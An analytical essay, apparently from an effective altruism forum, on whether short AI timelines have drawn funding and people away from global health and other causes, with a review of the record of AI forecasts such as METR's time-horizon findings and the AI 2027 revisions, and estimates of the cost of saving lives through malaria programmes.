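The author added more data and noted that some of the original observations no longer held. The new figures showed no overall decline, and GiveWell seemed to be maintaining its funding, though not keeping pace with EA funding as a whole. In Moore's full-year count, GiveWell's funding more than doubled.

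One objection in that discussion applies to every figure here. Many funders of rigorously tested health programmes have no connection with EA, and they may give more to such work than the funders counted here. The total that malaria charities receive may therefore not follow the trend in EA funding.

### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to the programmes that GiveWell recommends. Seven months later it raised the commitment to $1 billion. The money comes from its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the $1 billion nearly doubles the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

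The main reason was that Coefficient Giving had begun to expect far more money for global health, both from Good Ventures and from others. If many more donors arrive, they will fund the cheapest ways of saving lives, and each further life will cost more to save. A funder that already has cash can do more good by spending it before that happens. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so money spent now helps them prepare for larger sums later.

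To spend this much, Coefficient Giving had to accept less cost-effective grants. It measures grants against giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Its funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness it accepts, fell from about 2,000 times that benchmark to about 1,000 times, returning to its 2022–23 level. A health programme now meets the bar if it adds a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, rather than every $50.

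So much of the money went to GiveWell partly because GiveWell had the higher bar, and moving money to the funder with the higher bar does more good at no extra cost. Earlier in the year, GiveWell had cut its bar from 8 to 6 in its own units. Coefficient Giving calculated that its own new bar was about 4.5 in those units, so GiveWell's next grant would still do more good than Coefficient Giving's. Delegating to GiveWell also let Coefficient Giving expand quickly with little extra administration, and many of GiveWell's programmes deliver health care directly, which is easier to expand than research or advocacy.

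Shorter AI timelines were a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the whole world much richer and reduce the need for global health funding. Suppose a foundation has reserved $1 billion for health, to spend at $50 million a year for twenty years. If it comes to believe that the need will largely disappear after ten years, it should spend $100 million a year while the money can still save lives. When money is already reserved for health, the optimistic undercutting argument therefore has the opposite practical result, and the belief that AI will eventually defeat malaria is a reason to buy more nets now.

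If AI then comes late, the foundation will have nothing left for the second decade. Its regret would be smaller than that of a donor who stopped funding malaria work, because the early money would still have saved lives. Coefficient Giving's leaders have different AI timelines, and they call the implications for their health work "more nuanced" than for their AI work. The third reason they gave for the increase is that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster.

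Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge and warns that the money it expects later may never arrive. In September it extended the faster spending to the rest of its health portfolio and invited proposals for new funds that could each eventually absorb $100 million or more from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that its forecast multiplies three uncertain quantities: the value of very volatile assets, the share their owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts going to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is about as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

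Much of this money would come from the AI boom. In March, Berger expected the boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and MacAskill wrote that rising valuations of AI companies would give hundreds of people very large sums to donate. A crash in those valuations could therefore hurt global health as well as AI safety. The crash might coincide with the slowdown in AI progress that would prove short timelines wrong, just after health charities had expanded because they expected more money.

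GiveWell's grantmaking is already expanding. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and the 2026 total is likely to approach or exceed $1 billion. GiveWell's malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Lowering the bar for funding may add about $90 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made.

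### Catastrophic risks other than AI

The case that AI has displaced other work is stronger within catastrophic risks, though people disagree about the totals. A quick breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants, by the same author as the 2025 forum analysis, showed that compared with the previous five years, funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other catastrophic risks. A commenter replied that this did not match what was happening to organisations in the field. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had made large cuts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk.

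Both could be right, because the breakdown left out other funders. One of these, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, allocated about $34 million in 2025. By one estimate, $29 million of that went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and about $160,000 to other catastrophic risks. The person who made the estimate recalled that allocations in earlier years were more varied, with more for nuclear war and general resilience, but had not analysed those years in the same detail.

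Some organisations that receive grants have themselves shifted towards AI. Someone associated with ALLFED listed several groups that had moved almost entirely to AI, including Global Shield and the Institute for Law & AI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project). A funder can therefore end up with a mostly AI portfolio while supporting the same organisations. The totals are also hard to interpret because they depend on whether a grant is counted under the recipient's old subject or its new one.

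Donors who want to support a broader range of this work have fewer options than before. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that both funds the organization relied on in this area are closing. EA Funds has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, and Longview Philanthropy is ending its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators for new recommendations in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for assessment.

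Longview Philanthropy helped launch a $10 million consortium in 2025 to revive private funding for nuclear security, which is evidence against a uniform retreat from causes other than AI. The field's earlier decline had little to do with AI timelines. The MacArthur Foundation, then its largest private funder and not part of EA, withdrew in 2020, and annual funding fell from about $50 million to $30 million.

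Small organisations working on rarer disasters seem to have lost the most, because they have few other sources of money and were competing with AI projects for funders who already cared about preventing catastrophes. Malaria charities, by contrast, have GiveWell, whose 2025 funding all went to global health.

### What people in the movement prioritise

The main evidence on opinion is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities has analysed in several waves since 2015. In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated causes on a five-point scale, from giving a cause no resources to making it the top priority. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that AI risks and global health ranked joint highest, with around 70% of respondents rating each as a top or near-top priority. More respondents rated AI risks as the single top priority (35%) than global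 health (30%).

Global health had a clear lead in 2015. Support for most causes rose until about 2020 and then diverged, and climate change, mental health and nuclear security fell to their lowest ratings in 2024. Only AI risks and animal welfare have gained support steadily since the survey first included them. Many respondents who moved towards AI therefore did so well before the advances of the past two years, while support for animal welfare, one of the movement's proven causes, was also growing.

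The people most involved in EA favour AI more strongly. When the survey asked how the movement should divide its resources between broad groups of causes, highly engaged respondents gave an average of 39% to long-term causes, including catastrophic risks, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 30% to long-term causes and 46% to near-term ones. Highly engaged people are more likely to work in EA organisations, so their views probably influence decisions more than the average respondent's do.

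Across all respondents, the average allocation was about 37% to people in the near term, 35% to the long-term future and 24% to animals. In Moore's count, the nearest equivalents received roughly 50%, 30% and 10% of actual spending in 2025. The categories do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that if funders followed the survey, global health would lose money and animals would gain much more than AI would.

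The survey is a limited measure of reorientation. Different people answer each time, so the average may change because people join or leave as well as because people change their minds. Someone can also rate AI as the top priority and keep working at a malaria charity. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why no survey had followed in 2025. Without one, there is no comparable measure of how opinion has responded to the latest progress in AI.

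### Jobs

Nobody publishes a count of people moving from one cause to another. The closest figures are in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). The centre used public LinkedIn profiles to find people who had taken part in its programmes in the previous three years and held what it considers a high-impact job. The number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. These totals combine all causes. They also can't show what the programmes achieved, and about 30% of the growth came from professionals who already had such jobs and were new to the centre.

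AI safety organisations have more specific figures, but only for people joining the field. Kairos (2026), which supports students and others who want to enter it, identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Applications to its research training programme rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years.

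Kairos also describes people leaving university early, or giving up well-paid jobs in other industries, to enter AI safety. It once estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to start doing useful work. It now estimates five to nine months, and thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency. If timelines prove long, a student who left university early may have lost something even though no other EA cause did.

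It is unclear how many of the new recruits to AI safety came from elsewhere in EA. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, based on more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior people in the field, attributed the growth in AI safety staff both to effort moving within EA and to new people entering because the subject had become prominent. It cited Rethink Priorities' creation of an AI policy think tank as an example of the former, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

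GiveWell, a leading global health organisation, grew its research team from 38 to 79 people over two years. That doesn't rule out losses elsewhere. A small charity could lose an experienced director to AI without any of these figures changing. Because 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI, some of the people it advises may also never consider global health, and they would not appear in a count of people who left the field.

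### Campus groups

University groups have long been one of the main ways people join effective altruism, so a change there could affect every cause for years. MacAskill reported that campus AI safety groups are "often displacing EA groups", but gave no figures.

*AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the views of organisers at 13 universities, reports that AI safety groups grew in number from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Many began inside EA groups and then became more independent. Organisers disagreed about how far to distance themselves from EA, since a shared identity can put off students who are interested in only one of the two. In a workshop poll, most voters thought it unwise to hold joint social events with the local EA club. Kairos has since increased the number of AI safety organisers it supports from 15 a semester to over 100.

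The condition of EA groups is harder to judge. Reardon wrote in *Building Ideas-First EA* that a few groups at leading North American universities were thriving, naming Chicago, Berkeley and Yale, but that many had only one to three committed members and some universities had no group. Reardon was launching an organisation to revive such groups and so had a reason to stress the gaps, but also knew the campuses well.

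The Centre for Effective Altruism's figures show a modest recovery. In its larger support programme, the number of students completing an introductory course rose from about 650 in 2024 to 700 in 2025. In a smaller pilot at selected universities, it rose from 113 to 235. Li and colleagues describe these gains as part of a reversal after two years of moderate decline in most of the centre's programmes. The FTX scandal is another plausible cause of that decline, so weak EA groups are not by themselves evidence that AI safety groups displaced them.

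A 2022 census found 150 active university groups, plus 25 that served both a university and a city. The centre more recently had 72 in its main support programme, but groups can be active without joining it, so the difference doesn't show how many have closed. Testing MacAskill's impression would require following effective altruism and AI safety groups on the same campuses and asking their members what they would have joined otherwise. Even then, the effect on careers would take years to appear, because a student who chooses an AI safety group this autumn might otherwise have started work at a malaria charity only in 2029.

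## The charge of overconfidence and the record of forecasts

Anyone who moved money or a career to AI because of short timelines relied on a forecast. Critics say that clever people have often predicted an imminent transformation of the world and been wrong. Supporters reply that people who predicted slow progress in AI have also been wrong. Both claims are accurate, so the dispute is partly about which past forecasts today's short timelines most resemble.

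### Failed prophecies

A commenter under *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* placed short timelines in the reference class (the set of comparable past cases) of bold predictions about the future. One example was Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, in which he warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Another was the fear of runaway nanotechnology, or "grey goo", among some futurists in the 1980s and 1990s. Russell's failed prediction about the nuclear age belongs in the same class. The commenter added that investors were not betting on transformative AI, and that people in EA might hesitate to question short timelines if they could lose status or funding by doing so.

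Tobias Häberli, who wrote the post, found these points plausible but replied that many people had stopped relying on abstract arguments and were now watching trends in AI capabilities and investment. Those trends make AI forecasts different from warnings about grey goo, which nobody could measure, but less different from Ehrlich's, which also started from an observable trend. The world's population was growing fast, but Ehrlich underestimated how much more food farmers would learn to grow.

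Bouchard asks what share of predictions about the end of the world have come true, and suggests "0.00%?" For predictions of extinction, the observed rate has to be zero, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. The low rate is better evidence against predictions that survivors could have confirmed, such as mass famine or a single world government.

Earlier forecasts about AI are a closer reference class. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala started with 257 predictions dating back to the 1950s, selected the 95 that included a timeline for human-level AI, and reduced each timeline to a single year. More than a third of the 95 placed human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People had been saying "about twenty years" for decades, which suggests that it is a comfortable answer for someone who doesn't know.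 The study also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Today's short timelines don't fit this pattern well. A forecast of 2027 can be checked soon, whereas someone who names a date twenty years off may have retired by the time it arrives. The old forecasts now seem closer to long timelines. In his Forethought essay, Ord gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

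EA also has an older argument against acting on such forecasts. In the movement's early years, sceptics about speculative causes pointed out that even well-studied programmes often look worse on inspection. One published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life through deworming at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the figure almost a hundredfold, to $326.43. The sceptics, one of whom now runs an AI policy institute, argued that if researchers could be that wrong about deworming, they could be far more wrong about preventing extinction, where they get no feedback. They concluded that donors should fund proven programmes and support speculative work mainly when it would teach donors something.

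Faster AI progress doesn't answer that argument, which was mainly about whether anyone can tell which projects help.

### The bubble

Besides analogies, Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cited a calculation by Ord about reinforcement learning, a method that trains an AI system by rewarding successful attempts. Ord estimated that gaining as much from this method as from one past generation of GPT models would take about a million times the computing power used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Bouchard also cited Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, who had said that the age of scaling was over. In a survey from earlier that year, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

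Bouchard added that forecasts were moving later. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the expected date of AGI had shifted from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had predicted in March that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the time came, he said this was already true at Anthropic and some other companies, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Bouchard compared this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of grading his own failed predictions as "essentially correct".

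Commenters accepted some of this but doubted that it showed as much as Bouchard thought. A researcher who calls success "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, and the survey asked about current methods, not dates. The movement on Metaculus is also hard to interpret. In a footnote, Bouchard assumed the forecast would keep slipping three years per year and calculated that it would reach 2057 by 2033, though he admitted this was a ridiculous way to reason. The same reasoning gives an equally silly answer when forecasts are getting shorter. Ord's essay reproduces a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years, and extending that line would have put AGI only months away.

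Much of the financial evidence now suggests the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Customers do not usually increase their spending that quickly on something with no practical use, though companies can grow quickly while losing money. Anthropic has since gone public in what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called a blockbuster offering.

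None of this rules out a crash. Bouchard said only that the bubble would burst eventually, perhaps in six months and perhaps in three years or more. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two other forum users that runs to the end of 2026. One of their tests is whether quarterly data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, falls below $8.5 billion. The user betting on a crash put the chance of one at about 25%, and the other put it at about 4%. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than in the best-known short-timeline scenario, so a person can reject that scenario without expecting a crash.

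A crash would also be weaker evidence about AI than Bouchard hopes. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still went on to change the economy. Bouchard answers that the evidence is asymmetric. A computer that plays chess well may be nowhere near AGI, but one that can't play chess is certainly not close. Similarly, good profits from AI would prove little, but AI that failed to earn even ordinary profits would be a long way from replacing human workers. The argument is sound, but it applies only if AI fails commercially. If investors merely paid too much for a useful product, a crash would show only that AI companies had been overpriced.

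### Forecasts that were too slow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has accused EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, of the opposite mistake. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that its timelines, and those of EA more widely, were too long and that these beliefs controlled funding. His main example was a 2020 report by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra. The report estimated how much computing power training transformative AI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. Its median estimate was about thirty years away.

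People who replied to Yudkowsky thought that he exaggerated the report's influence. They also noted that Cotra had shortened her own timelines within two years, and that the report had given about a 25% chance by 2040, while Yudkowsky's own remarks from that period suggested a chance nearer 50%. It is hard to tell which of those estimates was better by waiting to see what happens. Kokotajlo recalled adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030 from the same model. This supports critics who call these models ad hoc, since the choice of inputs moved the answer by twenty years, but it also means that the model itself was not biased towards early dates.

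The clearest test of the sceptics' own judgement began in April 2022, when a LessWrong user published *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) after a week of striking research papers. The post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years, and urged EA to switch collectively to public advocacy about the risk. Commenters objected that it contained no plan. Some feared hasty and badly aimed laws, and one warned that the movement might give up its "ability to think carefully". Within days, the user withdrew the call for a fire alarm and apologised for a rash post, but stood by the probability.

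Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu worried that the post would push EA's leaders into something ill-considered, and offered to bet against it. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- scores above 80% on every subject in a broad test of academic knowledge
- a score above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems
- a score above 80% on competition programming problems
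- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run on a vast scale, for example one using $1 billion of hardware
- a robot that can reliably wash and put away dishes at about human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by January 2026, and two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 because he thought he was very likely to lose. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. The skeptics lost this bet, whereas the economist Julian Simon, who thought Ehrlich's warnings overblown, had won a ten-year bet with him about metal prices.

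Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines, because the benchmark trends were already visible. But the result doesn't show that the fire-alarm post was right. As commenters pointed out at the time, an even bet is only worth taking if you think you have a better than 50% chance of winning, and the post had claimed only 30%, for a much more extreme outcome. The post's window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029 and is still open. Three years after the retraction, one commenter argued that the post had been right and the pushback wrong. Another agreed that AI had developed as the author expected, but asked what EA was supposed to have done about it.

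A commenter also noted that, of the seven milestones, AI had passed all the academic and programming tests, but the dishwashing robot and the self-driving Tesla were still missing. This breakdown is more informative than a count of wins and losses. People who expected slow progress have repeatedly been wrong about exams, mathematics and programming, while people who expected fast progress have been wrong about cars, kitchens and other tasks that require AI to act in the physical world, as Musk has been nearly every year.

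Recent forecasts about software have also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reported that its author's predictions for 2026, made on 14 January, had proved much too conservative about software engineering within weeks. The author had just joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A machine-learning researcher commenting on the fire-alarm post said that over about fifteen years their forecast had fallen from 60–90 years to 40–60, then 15–30, then 2–15. Bouchard's complaint about forecasters who keep postponing their dates also applies to this person, who kept moving the date closer. Anyone whose forecast always moves the same way is probably reacting too little to each new piece of evidence.

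### METR's findings in November 2026

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half of the time. The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

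*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is close to the worry that Bouchard took from Ord. In November, according to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But growth can slow and still be exponential, so this finding doesn't settle whether the slowdown has begun.

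The measure has limits. A system fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. *How to game the METR plot* criticized an earlier version for having only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise the result a lot. Those tasks were mainly in cybersecurity and machine learning, where AI companies deliberately train their models to do well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that AI does substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

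The November update addressed part of this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. AI did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, so the trend in programming may not carry over to choosing a research direction or running a ministry.

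A second METR study, published two weeks earlier, examined whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and analysing internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index combining many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

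METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That share matters more than the acceleration itself, because a company can also speed up for a while by hiring people and buying chips. If AI is the main cause, better AI should speed up the work further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop this, and that simple extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Mowshowitz also acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

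Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The study is still much better than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the data, but a donor who relies on it is trusting METR's judgement about documents the donor can't read.

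### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known short-timeline forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes in detail how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside it, included the question of whether the team really expected things to move so fast, and the answer began "Sort of no". Many newspapers still reported the date as a prediction, which was easy to do because the title contained the year.

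The most detailed outside critique came from a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of the models behind the scenario extended the trend in METR's time horizons, and one version of it assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The early date came largely from the assumed shape of the curve and very little from what AI could do at the time.

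The forecasters have since conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards. The team now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

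Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the events they had imagined for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. So the scenario was too fast, though by much less than the comparison with Musk's Teslas would suggest.

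The team's forecasts have moved both earlier and later, as the table shows. The table covers three milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. The third milestone is AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

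| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Events of *AI 2027* | 2027 most likely, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| March 2026 | AI at the level of top experts | Kokotajlo's median 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's chance 50% before 2029 |
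| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters say probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI at the level of top experts | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April change came from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November one was mostly a response to METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Bouchard's complaint in December 2025 that "AI 2027" had become "AI 2029" was fair at the time, but a year later the same people are back at 2027.

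The November forecast is still fragile, because a single report can shift it by a year or more and the next could shift it back. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple methods, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and one of which put it in the middle of 2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The methods draw heavily on the same evidence from one company, so they could all be wrong together despite their agreement. The team published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They hadn't yet settled on why their earlier model had failed.

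### When a named year passes

Ord compared several forecasters in his March 2026 essay for Forethought. For AI at the level of top experts, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, and he gave only about a 10% chance of arrival within three years.

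The two forecasts overlap a good deal. On Kokotajlo's March figures, there was a 72% chance that AI would still be short of these levels in January 2029, and on Ord's there was about a 90% chance. If that happens, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Ord by five to four, which is only a small shift. If AI is still short of these levels in early 2031, the figures are roughly 50% and 80%, and the odds in Ord's favour rise to eight to five. These odds are approximate because the two men were forecasting different milestones. Even so, the most likely year of a wide distribution can pass without telling us much, and events would not clearly separate these two forecasts until well into the 2030s.

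Ord fears the public won't see it this way. He expects many people to treat the end of 2027 as the moment the scenario failed, and to dismiss anyone connected with it.

Since November, there would be more reason to do so. Lifland and colleagues gave a range whose midpoint is a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028. At that midpoint, the absence of such AI would favour someone who had said 5% by nearly two to one. That wouldn't refute their forecast, but it would be stronger evidence against it than the passing of 2028 would have been against the March forecast. Their forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. This condition could become the excuse that Bouchard predicted, but the team stated it in advance, so anyone can check whether a slowdown took place.

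Bets are a less useful check than they seem. Kokotajlo has accepted $1,000 from someone who doubts that AGI will exist by June 2030, and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't exist by then. Paying him first solves the problem that money may be worthless to him if he wins. But the terms are close to those of an ordinary loan, so someone could accept them even if they thought AGI by that date was quite unlikely.

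Among forecasters who publish full distributions, disagreement has narrowed. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 answers were about 30% sooner, though individual answers still ranged from a few years to centuries. Those surveys are now three years old, and Ord's essay is older than METR's November findings, so informed people probably now expect AI to arrive earlier than these sources indicate.

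### Capabilities and effects

Nearly all of the evidence that has moved forecasts in 2026 concerns what AI can do, especially in software, rather than how it affects the economy. After offering his bet, Barnett said he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on some benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He noted that AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers usually invented harder ones each time. He lost the bet on benchmarks, but his view about the gap has held up better.

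Part of the difference between Kokotajlo's median and Ord's may come from the same gap. Kokotajlo was forecasting a capability, AI that matches top experts, which a laboratory could have before most people noticed any change. Ord was forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, which requires people to build things, run experiments and use the results. His date could be several years later than Kokotajlo's even if they agreed about how fast AI capabilities would advance.

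There is some evidence that AI is having effects. Customers are paying AI companies far more each year, and if METR is right, AI has already sped up research at one company. That speedup matters because it could bring later capabilities sooner, but it is an effect on AI research itself. It happened at an organisation full of programmers, where computers can check much of the work and nobody had to wait for a regulator, a harvest or a shipment, all of which delay a malaria programme.

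Donors who left other causes for fear of losing control of AI have much better evidence for short timelines than they had a year ago, because that danger depends on capabilities. Donors who stopped funding bed nets because they expected AI to end malaria soon have gained far less evidence. The forecasts about mathematics problems are less relevant to them than those about the dishwashing robot and the self-driving Tesla, where optimists have usually predicted success too early.

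## What beneficiaries lose if timelines run long

Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in sub-Saharan Africa, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. If AI has not changed that by the mid-2030s, donors who stopped paying for nets and medicines will have given up lives they could have saved. The number is easy to overstate, because the usual figures for the cost of saving a life describe an average donation, whereas a donor who leaves takes away the last dollars in the budget, and other funders may replace some of them.

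### From a dollar to a death averted

Charities can buy and deliver a net for about $6, but GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life with nets costs $5,500. At those prices, a charity hands out about 900 nets for every death it prevents.

The main reason, GiveWell explains, is that most children who receive a net would have survived without one, because they would have avoided infection or recovered from it. Nets also wear out, some mosquitoes resist the insecticide, and others bite people before bedtime. GiveWell therefore takes the effect measured in studies, reduces it to allow for these problems, and applies it to the malaria death rate where the charity works.

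GiveWell also adjusts its estimates for how other funders will respond. In one example (GiveWell, 2024), a $3,000 donation to prevent malaria seems at first to avert 1.3 deaths. But the donation leads other funders to move some of their money to different programmes, which lowers the estimate to 1.0.

The table gives GiveWell's averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell rounds the cost per death up to the nearest $500, and the last column divides that cost by the cost of one unit.

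| Programme | Cost of one unit | Cost per death averted | Units per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 | 1,750 children |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 570 children |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 | 31 infants |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 920 nets |

The cost of saving a life varies by place as well as by programme. Malaria medicine saved a life for about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno but for $6,500 in Togo, where it cost twice as much to treat each child.

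GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and thinks nobody should take them literally. In trials, vitamin A reduced child deaths by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant highly because it can choose the places where supplements help most. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists uncertainties about malaria medicine, including that an observational study of large programmes found smaller effects than the trials did, and that wider use may increase drug resistance.

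Malaria as a whole hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion of GiveWell funding for prevention, and in May GiveWell (2026) was planning a report on why. Deaths might have risen without the nets, so this doesn't show that they fail, but it is a good reason to treat $5,500 only as a rough guide to the scale of the cost.

### A hypothetical withdrawal

Suppose, as an invented example, that donors withdrew $100 million a year from programmes like these for five years. At $5,000 per death averted, the missing $500 million would have saved 100,000 lives. If other donors replaced 40% of the money, the loss would be 60,000 lives.

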